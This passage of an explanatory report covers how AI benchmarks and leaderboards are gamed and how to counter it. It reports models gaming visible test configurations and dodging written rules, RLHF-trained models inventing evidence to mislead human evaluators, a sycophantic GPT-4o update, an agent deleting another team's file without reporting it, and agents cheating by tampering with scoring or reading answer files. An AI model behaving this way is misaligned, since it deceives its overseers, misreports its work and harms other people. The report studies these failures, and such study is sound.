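2. Compare it with the error rate that the leaderboard currently shows for that team.
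3. If the new error rate is lower by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it.
4. Otherwise, show the old figure again.

Suppose the step is 1 percentage point and the leaderboard shows 20%. A submission with an error rate of 19.4% leaves the figure at 20%, while one with 18.7% changes it to 19%. If the figure doesn't change, the contestant can't tell whether the submission was slightly better than the previous best or much worse. The contestant would therefore learn very little from the random sets in the attack above.

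The proof works by counting what a contestant could learn. With a step of 1 point, the published figure can fall only about 100 times, even after a million submissions. This limits the number of different histories a contestant could see, and so the number of submissions that those histories could lead to. A standard bound on sampling error then covers all of these possible submissions at once. For k submissions and n test questions, the largest error on the leaderboard is, with high probability, at most of the order of

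$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Under Kaggle's approach, the error can grow with the square root of k, the number of submissions. On a test with n = 1,000 questions, raising k from 100 to 10,000 multiplies that square root by 10 but the Ladder's bound by only about 1.1. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of (log k / n)<sup>1/2</sup>.

The guarantee is loose for tests of realistic size. With 10,000 questions, 1,000 submissions and a step of 5 points, the theorem guarantees only that the published figure is within about 16 points of the best submission's true error rate, with 95% probability. The Ladder did much better than this in experiments. Under an attack designed to inflate scores, it showed only a small bias, while the accuracy of Kaggle's method fell quickly. On real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the two methods produced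 leaderboards that did not differ significantly. Blum and Hardt also provide a version with no step size to choose, which publishes a new score only if the improvement is statistically significant.

In this theorem, the "true" error rate is the average over an unlimited supply of fresh questions scored in the same way. On a preference benchmark, the Ladder would keep a model's published score close to what the same judge would give it on fresh prompts. This protects against overfitting to the sample of prompts, but not against a flaw in the judge. If the judge gives padded answers higher scores, a model that pads its answers will score well on fresh prompts too, and the Ladder will correctly publish the higher score.

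The Ladder also works only if the organiser controls every score. Anyone can run Arena-Hard, so a developer can test thousands of variants in private and report the result of only one.

### Several entries from one developer

The simplest form of the Ladder tracks each team separately, which assumes that nobody has a second account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. If a contestant had ten accounts, the organiser would need a test about ten times as large to keep the same accuracy.

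Extra entries can also move other models up or down on a leaderboard built from head-to-head comparisons. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examined the effect of adding ten copies of whichever model helps a chosen model most. The chosen model usually rose one to seven places, but one jumped from 19th to 4th. This is possible because real votes don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly. A model may do unusually well against one opponent, and more battles against that opponent then raise its rating.

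*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proposes a rule that would make duplicate entries less useful. Each developer ranks its own models, and no model can receive a higher score than one its developer ranked above it. The identical copies that Singh and colleagues entered on Arena scored 1052 and 1069. Under this rule, if they had ranked the 1052 copy higher, both would have received 1052. Developers must submit their rankings before seeing any votes, so they can't know which copy will score higher by chance, and entering more copies no longer raises their expected top score.

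The rule gives some developers a reason to misreport the order. A developer might have a proprietary model that cannot top the overall ranking and a slightly weaker open model that could lead the ranking of open models. If the developer truthfully ranks the proprietary model first, an unlucky score for that model would lower the open one too. The paper also considers a version of the rule that overrides the developer's order once there are enough votes to show which model is better.

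### Hiding the questions but publishing the design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. Content includes the prompts, answer keys and rules for scoring and combining results. Design covers what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. They recommend keeping the content private and making the design public, and compare five existing tests with that ideal.

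| Test | Mostly private | Mostly public | Main weakness for testing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, a US college admissions exam | Current questions | Specifications, and studies of how well scores predict college grades | Designed for people, who can't memorise a whole test |
| US government tests of face recognition | Test images, often even afterwards | Protocols, results and error analyses | Limited information about the exact tasks |
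| SEAL, run by the data company Scale AI | Prompts and scoring thresholds | General method and broad categories | Outsiders can't reproduce the results |
| Arena | New prompts, until users submit them | Ranking method and some of the data | Some developers see far more prompts than others |
| HELM, run by Stanford University | Very little | Prompts, answers and scoring code | Developers can train on the questions |

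Secrecy can also discourage narrow preparation. Truong and colleagues cite an economic model in which an organiser chooses at random between two sets of weights and doesn't reveal which. Preparing for only one set is then risky, so a cautious developer prepares for both. The result depends on the developer being risk-averse and knowing more about its own strengths than the organiser does.

Hidden test questions are hard to keep secret from AI developers because a benchmark must send each prompt to the model in full. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can record the prompt and train on it later. Scale AI therefore excludes models from SEAL if they may already have been exposed to the prompts this way. Truong and colleagues recommend replacing hidden questions regularly and limiting repeated use.

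Their definition of content includes the scoring rule, so a preference benchmark that followed their advice would also hide its judge. This seems unwise, because a secret judge may share the weaknesses of a public one. Liu and colleagues' Llama models fooled GPT-4.1 without having been trained against it. Hiding the judge would also prevent outsiders from looking for those weaknesses. It is better to hide fresh prompts, because the organiser can publish them, along with the answers and verdicts, once it stops using them. Outsiders could then check the quality of the test, though only after people had already used the rankings.

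### When the examiner also sells training data

The public has to trust whoever runs a private test. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while also ranking their models. A company in this position has a financial reason to write tests that suit its clients. It could also favour them unintentionally if the people who write its training data also judge the models, since they may prefer answers that resemble their own.

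Bansal and Maini simulated this second problem with an experiment like Li and colleagues' on preference leakage. GPT-4o stood in for the staff of one imaginary company and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the staff of another. Each wrote 10,000 training answers for its own copy of a Mistral model, then judged both copies' answers to the AlpacaEval prompts.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-4o's student | Preferred Claude's student | Ratings (GPT-4o's student / Claude's student) |
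|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% | 1003 / 996 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% | 959 / 1040 |

The choice of judge decided which model came first, though neither judge had seen the test prompts in advance or had any reason to cheat. But language models stood in for human experts, whose tastes may vary more. Bansal and Maini also say they saw no such effect in SEAL's actual rankings. They recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties to developers, and that different organisations handle training and evaluation.

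Developers may also try to influence what a benchmark measures. In the economic model of *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), the incentive to do so grows with the rewards for a high score and with how easily outsiders can sway the design. A company that is strong in coding could lobby for more coding questions, and every published score would still be accurate. Publishing the design helps because others can see what changed and ask why.

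### Replacing questions without losing the trend

Regularly replacing the test prompts limits how long a leaked prompt or a learned trick remains useful, much as rubric dropout does by changing the criteria during training. It also makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model's win rate against a fixed baseline falls from 60% to 55% when the prompts change, the new prompts may suit the baseline better.

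Organisers can check whether new prompts caused a drop in scores by running several unchanged models on both the old and the new prompts. If most of them fall by about 5 points, the prompts are the likely cause. This becomes difficult when companies withdraw old models. Organisers can also keep some old prompts in the new set, but those are the most likely to have leaked.

The overlap can help to detect leaks, because a model that has trained on the old prompts should do unusually well on them. Truong and colleagues cite an extreme case in which GPT-4 solved 10 of 10 older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of 10 recent ones. When the judge changes, the old and new judges similarly need to grade the same answers for a while. Otherwise, a model could appear to improve only because the new judge is more lenient.

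### Gaming that nobody asked for

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, tested how well a hidden check works when AI models do the optimising. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each tried to speed up graphics processor (GPU) programs for scientific computing and cryptography. In each round, a model received the best program so far and detailed results, then wrote a new version. It replaced the old one if it scored higher on a few visible configurations, such as particular problem sizes. After the last round, Gallego tested the best program on a hidden configuration. Nobody told the models to game the score, and the instructions required programs that worked in general.

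In 53 cases, the winning program was at least 5% faster than the original on the visible configurations. In 16 of these (30%), the improvement did not carry over to the hidden configuration.

| Reason | Cases | Example (speed relative to the original program) |
|---|---|---|
| The program was tuned for the visible configurations and slow on others | 9 | 8.1 times on visible, 0.9 times on hidden |
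| The program gave wrong results on the hidden configuration | 2 | 36.5 times on visible, wrong on hidden |
| The method suited patterns in the visible data | 3 | 6.9 times on visible, 1.02 times on hidden |
| The hidden configuration left no room for improvement | 2 | 1.4 times on visible, 1.01 times on hidden |

The last two cases are harmless, so 14 of the 53 winners (26%) had failures that reflected a real problem. But the hidden test also missed some gaming. Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the hidden configuration, and models wrote special code for it. When Gallego removed this information and repeated the searches, the special code that depended on it disappeared. On one task, GPT-5.5's code fell from 2.3 times the original speed to 0.68 times on the hidden configuration. Removing the information didn't help when the hidden value was a common standard that a model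 could guess.

Written rules were also easy to get around. One task prohibited programs with the test's settings built in, so the winning program read the setting when it ran and switched to code written for that value. Searching the code for such switches is a simple first check, but it would have missed a program that ran at about a third of its original speed on the hidden configuration for reasons not visible in the code.

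Gallego also calculated the guaranteed margin of error for the visible score after ten rounds on three configurations. Even if the models had learned only which of two programs was better in each round, the margin would have been wider than the whole range of possible scores. Narrowing it to a tenth of that range would have required about 530 configurations with this limited feedback, or about 67,000 with the detailed feedback the models actually received.

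The 30% figure is rough because Gallego used one type of chip and ran one search of 10 to 15 rounds for each model and task. When he repeated three searches, one failure recurred through a different shortcut, and one of the original speed gains did not reappear.

A computer can time these programs and check their results, so the hidden configuration tested the goal itself. For chatbot answers, hidden prompts graded by the usual judge would only test the proxy again. Still, with chatbots too, ordinary selection on a visible score can produce gaming without any intent, and a hidden test should differ from the visible one in ways developers can't list in advance. New prompts from the same users resemble a new problem size that a model could easily guess. A different group of users, a different judge or a practical task based on the answer would be a stricter test.

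### Why the race to overtake may never settle

Several researchers have used game theory to study how developers would respond to a leaderboard if they all acted rationally. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) assumes that each model has a single underlying quality, and that its developer can pay for extra training that raises only the benchmark score. It also assumes that better models score higher after the same amount of extra training, that this training has diminishing returns, and that catching up never becomes easier for a weaker model at higher scores. Developers are assumed to know the quality of each other's models, and their reward depends on rank.

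The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer can gain by changing only its own effort. They proved that any equilibrium ranks the models by underlying quality, and that nobody spends anything on benchmark-specific training. But an equilibrium exists only if, for every neighbouring pair of ranks,

$$\text{cost of overtaking the model above} \;\geq\; \text{extra reward for the higher rank}$$

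Suppose first place is worth $10 million more than second, and the developer of the second-best model can overtake the best by spending $1 million. It will spend the money. The developer of the better model can then retake the lead, after which its rival has no reason to keep spending. Once the rival stops, the leader can save money by stopping too, which gives the rival a reason to spend again. The ranking may therefore be wrong at any given moment, even though the only stable ranking would be the correct one.

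As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose tune-before-test, in which the organiser trains every model on the same benchmark-specific data before testing it. Further training of this kind then improves scores less. They estimated the effect with five Qwen2.5 models on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without the organiser's training, a developer needed only 18 training steps to change the ranking. After the organiser had given every model 3,000 steps, a developer would have needed another 384,668. That last figure comes from extending the fitted curves more than a hundred times beyond the measured range, so it suggests the effect is large but is not a precise estimate.

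Tune-before-test is a poor fit for preference benchmarks. The theory assumes that with equal preparation, the better model gets the higher score. If the judge rewards padding, the organiser would be training every model to pad, and the final ranking would show which model best suited that judge's preferences after training. The organiser also needs access to train the models, which companies may not allow for proprietary ones.

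A simpler step, suggested by the equilibrium condition, is to make a one-place lead less valuable. When prizes or publicity go only to the winner, first place is worth much more than second. A leaderboard that showed statistically indistinguishable models as tied would give developers less reason to chase the last few points.

### What a win rate rewards

Developers who compete honestly for the highest win rate can still build models that serve users poorly. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) assumes that people use several models for different tasks. They usually pick the best model for each task but sometimes make mistakes, especially when two models are close in quality. Each developer has a fixed amount of quality to divide among the tasks.

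In one of the researchers' examples, an existing model has a quality of 5 on each of two tasks, and a new developer has 12 points to allocate. The table extends the example to show what users get. Weighted win rate, the alternative the researchers propose, multiplies the chance that users pick a model by the quality of its answer.

| New model's quality on the two tasks | Average win rate | Average weighted win rate | Average quality users receive |
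|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 6.0 | 8.5 |

A developer who wants the highest win rate will make a model that is slightly better at everything. Users would gain more from a specialist, because they could use it for the task it does best and keep the old model for the rest. Donahue and Raghavan prove that developers with enough quality to allocate will even out their win rates across tasks, and that in those cases using a weighted win rate instead leaves users strictly better off.

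They also show that improving a model can make users worse off. If one model has a quality of 5 and its rival improves from 1 to 4, the average quality that users receive falls from 4.9 to 4.7, because users pick the weaker model by mistake more often.

The weighted version would also require voters to rate each answer, which brings back the problem of inconsistent rating scales. The theory also assumes that the true quality of each answer is known. If voters overrate confident or flattering answers, weighting by their ratings could reward confidence and flattery twice.

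*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) looks at a related weakness, that a single overall rating can hide differences between groups of users. It applies a condition from committee elections to the top of the ranking, roughly that no large group of users should prefer some excluded model to every model on the list.

### How much of a benchmark a developer must rig

How a benchmark combines its parts also affects how easily someone can rig it. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat each dataset as a voter and each model as a candidate. Training on a dataset's questions is then like bribing a voter to move one candidate up. They calculated the smallest number of datasets a developer would have to train on for a given model to come first.

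The study used two collections of tests with answer keys, MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) and BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models). The table shows the share of datasets needed for the median model.

| How the benchmark combines results | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 28% | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Majority of datasets in each head-to-head comparison | 51% | 50% |
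| Average win rate | 78% | 92% |

Average scores are easy to manipulate because a large gain on a few datasets can make up for being behind on the rest. If a model is 5 points behind on average across 57 subjects, it needs 285 extra points in total. Raising its score from 60% to 100% on eight subjects would be enough. A win rate limits how much each subject can contribute, since the most a model can do on any subject is beat every rival.

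These figures are for typical models, and those already near the top need fewer datasets. With at most five MMLU subjects, 14% of the models could reach first place under average scores and 5% under average win rates. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of datasets needed is NP-hard under average win rate, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. This offers little protection, because standard software found the answer for both benchmarks.

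The analysis favours the manipulator by assuming that training on a dataset produces a perfect score without hurting performance elsewhere. Win rates also have a drawback, because adding or removing a model can change how the others rank. Partly for this reason, HELM replaced win rates with average scores in one of its benchmarks in 2025.

Average win rate would be much less robust on a preference benchmark whose categories all share one judge. A developer has to train on each MMLU subject separately, but a habit that appeals to the judge can raise a model's score in writing, coding and health advice at the same time. Using different judges for different categories would make this harder, provided the judges don't share a bias.

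### Competition on Arena in practice

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) compares this kind of theory with data. In its model, developers divide investment among several abilities to raise their win rate, and the cost of improving each ability varies by developer. Developers with similar costs tend to produce similar models, while lasting differences in cost can keep models distinct. This result is less pessimistic than Donahue and Raghavan's, which assumes that every ability has the same cost.

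The researchers then examined Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, focusing on eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. When a developer released a new top model, it tended to improve most in the categories where the developer's previous one had been furthest behind the leader. For every extra 10 points the previous model had trailed in a category, the new one tended to improve by about 4.8 points more. Some of this pattern could be due to chance, because when a model's rating is unluckily low, the next model will seem to improve, but the researchers' checks suggest that chance explains only a small part.

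Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between first and 10th place shrank by 53%, the gap between first and 20th by 61%, and the gap between first and 50th by 66%. Yet the models did not all develop the same strengths. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer did either better in every quarter than its overall rating would predict, or worse in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, were consistently better at creative writing than their overall ratings would predict. These differences grew at first and later shrank, so it is unclear whether models will eventually become alike.

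Usage also became less concentrated among developers. On OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure gives more weight to developers with a larger share of the text processed. Competition on leaderboards could explain the change, but so could prices and new releases, and OpenRouter covers only part of the market. Raman and colleagues don't claim that Arena caused any of these trends.

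The narrowing gaps matter for Chen and colleagues' theory because overtaking a rival takes less effort when models are close together. If a higher rank is worth as much as before, developers now have more reason to tune for small gains than they did in 2024. The Arena data can't show how much of the catching up came from such tuning, because ratings rise in the same way whether an improvement helps users or only wins votes.

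Raman and colleagues' model also implies that organisers influence what developers work on through the weight they give each category. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates 13 benchmarks that give more weight to reasoning and coding than users do, and too little to communication and, later, safety. In the simulation, developers who follow the scores invest in the wrong mix of abilities. The researchers assumed this mismatch, so the simulation doesn't measure how far real benchmarks differ from users' needs. To choose better weights, an organiser would need evidence of what people use models for and whether the answers help them.

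## Human approval, measured outcomes and real usefulness

Most checks on LLM judges eventually rely on people, who rate the winning answers or confirm that a suspected exploit is real. These checks work only if people can still tell good answers from bad ones after a model has learned to win their approval.

### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this common training method, developers collect human ratings, train a scoring model to predict them, and then train the language model to earn higher predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

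In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

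The table shows the results for three training signals. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, scoring model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, scoring model trained on Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
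| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could still pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

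The time limits probably mattered a lot. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Arena's voters have no time limit, but few are likely to spend 15 minutes checking an answer.

### A dispute over the set-up

Wen and colleagues presented the effect as a natural result of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this after examining the code. During training, the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens. In their test, GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The scoring models received no part of the passage. The language model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the scoring models couldn't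 reward it for being right, which left persuasion as the main way to raise the score.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Arena votes, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the passages and hid them from the scoring model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on access to the passage. The programming task had a milder version of this flaw, because the experiment's code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens.

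Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They argue that developers with limited computing power often shorten their inputs, and that hiding the passage from the scoring model imitates people who don't have time to check a long document. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended.

The critics seem right that the experiment can't show how often ordinary training misleads people, especially as the original paper mentioned neither limitation. But real evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. Their model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured how convincing those wrong answers were. Their result also supports preference training in one respect, since a scoring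 model built from Arena votes improved accuracy once it was given the evidence.

### A flattering update that passed its tests

Chandna and colleagues accept that models in public use have learned to please people at the expense of honesty. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks done before the release.

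| Check | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good |
| A trial with a small number of users, measuring ratings, side-by-side choices and usage | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| A launch test specifically for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) | OpenAI didn't have one |

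OpenAI released the update because users had responded positively to it, but later said that releasing it was the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it had enough evidence to change the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

The update had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolates the cause. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

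The trial had much the same weakness as a held-out judge that shares the training judge's errors. Users' ratings helped train the model and then helped determine whether the training had worked. If people tend to reward agreement, new users will probably do so too, and a larger trial would only measure their approval more precisely. But OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, after the release, so the feedback may have helped expose the problem as well as cause it.

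OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a release even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned an optional early trial for some updates. Giving testers more say has drawbacks, because outsiders can't easily check a vague impression and testers may dislike a change that helps users.

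### One medical answer graded three ways

When a task has a checkable result, such as whether a program passes its tests, evaluators can ignore how persuasively a model describes its work. But those tests usually don't measure whether the explanation was clear, whether the tone suited a nervous beginner, or whether the program was worth writing. People can consider all of this when they choose which response they prefer, which is also why a model can raise its score by improving only the presentation.

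Suppose someone has had a swollen, painful calf since a long flight two days ago and asks whether seeing a doctor can wait. Swelling and pain like this can be signs of a blood clot, so the person should see a doctor that day. Answer A is long and reassuring. It mentions a clot among several possible causes, explains how doctors test for one, lists warning signs, suggests resting the leg, and recommends an appointment if the swelling doesn't go down. Answer B says in three sentences to see a doctor today because of the risk of a clot, and to call an ambulance for chest pain or breathlessness.

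A rubric might give 4 points for advising same-day care, 3 for mentioning a clot, 3 for warning signs, and 2 each for other causes, tests and self-care. Answer A earns 12 of the 16 points without advising same-day care, the most important item, and answer B earns 10. These figures, like the others in the table, are invented.

| Measure | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 60% | 40% |
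| Rubric score | 75% | 63% |
| Readers who see a doctor that day | 55% | 85% |

The answer that leaves more people at risk wins the vote and scores higher on the rubric. A better rubric could fail any answer that omits same-day care. A judge with no rubric might also notice the omission, much as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel reversed its preference when it judged without the rubrics.

The last row can mislead too, because an answer that frightened everyone with a sore leg into going to hospital would score even higher. Evaluators would need to include people with harmless cramp, count unnecessary visits, and make a value judgement about how many such visits are acceptable for each clot treated early.

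Measuring outcomes also requires many participants. If 80% of readers act correctly after one answer and 85% after another, a trial would need about 900 people per answer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That trial would compare only two answers to one question, whereas Arena can collect votes on thousands of questions from people already using it.

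### Self-reports and measured results

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' impressions with their measured working time in a 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer.

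Those tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The 39-point gap between belief and measurement is more relevant here, because the experts were judging their own familiar work. Most kept using the AI tool after the trial, perhaps because they were wrong about its speed or because they valued something else, such as work that felt less tiring.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, may have underestimated how much time AI saved. With newer tools, AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% among developers from the first trial and 4% among new recruits, although both margins of error included no change. METR considered the estimates unreliable because many developers withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. If AI helped most with those tasks, the developers' choices reflected savings that the timed tasks missed.

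In health, a good answer from a model may not lead to a good decision. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain a medical scenario and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group.

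Some participants left out important symptoms, and some didn't follow correct suggestions. A test that grades only the model's answer to a complete description would miss both problems. The participants were imagining an illness, though, and the models are now old, so we can't judge from this trial how well current chatbots help real patients.

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, takes an intermediate approach. Models produce real work products from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs and engineering plans, and professionals compare them with an expert's version without knowing which is which. In the first results, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of cases. Claude did especially well on appearance, including slide layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate.

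GDPval records which version professionals preferred, not whether the contract held up or the client could use the plan. These judges are better able than casual voters to notice a bad contract clause, but this report still classes GDPval as a preference benchmark, and developers could game it in much the same ways as other preference benchmarks.

### Predictive validity

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict an outcome that matters. For example, researchers check whether SAT scores predict college grades. To measure a preference benchmark's predictive validity, researchers could rank several models by win rate and by how much they helped people, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

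In June 2026, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, proposed using predictive validity to rank AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Their version is narrower, because it measures how well ranks on one set of tasks predict ranks on others. They propose three tests, from mildest to strictest:

- **New scenarios:** hold back a random sample of the benchmark's tasks.
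- **New categories:** rank agents on one kind of equipment, such as chillers, and test them on another, such as hydraulic pumps.
- **Altered scenarios:** reword the request, rename equipment, change dates or add irrelevant details without changing the underlying task.

A correlation describes a whole leaderboard and can't place one agent above another. Patel and colleagues therefore also suggest a score for each agent:

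$$PV = \alpha\,\bar{Y} - \beta\,\sigma - \gamma\,\mathrm{IQR}$$

Here Ȳ is the agent's average result on the original tasks, σ is the standard deviation of its rank across the three tests, and IQR is the spread of the middle half of its results on individual tasks. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts.

Suppose the weights are 1, 0.05 and 0.2. Agent X averages 0.80, ranks 1st, 6th and 9th in the three tests, and has an IQR of 0.4. The standard deviation of its ranks is about 3.3, so its score is 0.80 − 0.05 × 3.3 − 0.2 × 0.4, or about 0.56. Agent Y averages 0.76, ranks 2nd, 3rd and 3rd, and has an IQR of 0.3, which gives it about 0.68. Agent Y scores higher because its results are steadier.

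As an odd side effect, the formula also penalizes an agent for inconsistency if it ranks 9th on the mildest test and 1st on the two harder ones. Patel and colleagues present the formula as a proposal to test and haven't settled on its weights or form.

Their main evidence comes from a 149-team competition on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. In the planning part, the rank correlation between public and hidden results was 0.69 across 20 teams, and average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. In the execution part, the correlation was −0.13 across only 13 teams, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45. So the public ranking predicted the hidden ranking fairly well for planning, but there is too little data to say much about execution.

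Patel and colleagues also say that a correlation of at least 0.85 in two of the three tests would count against their position, as would the top three agents almost always staying in the top five on new tasks. Proposals of this kind don't usually commit to such thresholds in advance.

For preference benchmarks, the choice of judge matters more than the choice of new tasks, since a judge that rewards padding on both sets of tasks could produce an excellent correlation. Patel and colleagues recommend including some measures that don't depend on a judge. They cite Gaia2, which compares an agent's actions with steps that people marked as necessary. In a test on 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of the attempts Gaia2's checker accepted were correct, and it accepted 95% of the correct ones.

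### How Arena evaluates agents

Arena has moved part of the way from measuring opinions to measuring outcomes with Agent Arena, which counts downloads and retries. These actions take more effort than a vote and relate to work users want done. They are still ambiguous, because someone may download a report before noticing that its figures are wrong, or ask for another attempt because the first was promising.

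In December 2026, Arena also published a preview of a safety ranking for agents, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes in *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026). Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request to 15 open-weight models five times in an isolated environment, and other models graded whether the agent had helped with the request.

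| Model | Runs in which it helped |
|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 3.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.4% |
| Average of all 15 | about 15% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 44.2% |

MiniMax M3.1 Flash helped with 44.2% of requests on a single attempt, and helped at least once with 68.3% when given five attempts at each. If each attempt had independently had a 44.2% chance of getting help, the second figure would have been about 95%. The lower figure suggests that the model consistently refused some kinds of request and often accepted others.

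In the test, according to 凤凰网, the model had already taken an action before its final refusal in 29.5% of cases. A judge reading only the final message would miss these cases. Agents that began by using a tool helped with the request 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began by writing a reply.

This ranking measures whether agents go along with harmful requests, not whether they exceed their permissions during ordinary work. The preview compares only open models, and Arena planned to test closed ones such as GPT, Claude and Gemini later.

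### Agents that cheat on checkable tasks

Replacing votes with a measured result doesn't prevent gaming either. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

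The table combines figures from Gray Swan's page with others reported by the Ukrainian site InternetUA in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
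| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so you can't reliably predict how a model behaves from the company that made it. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to check what counted as cheating.

Cheating can inflate a model's success rate. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity challenges, in which an agent proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. With the standard instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. Counting those passes as failures lowers the success rate to 26.1%.

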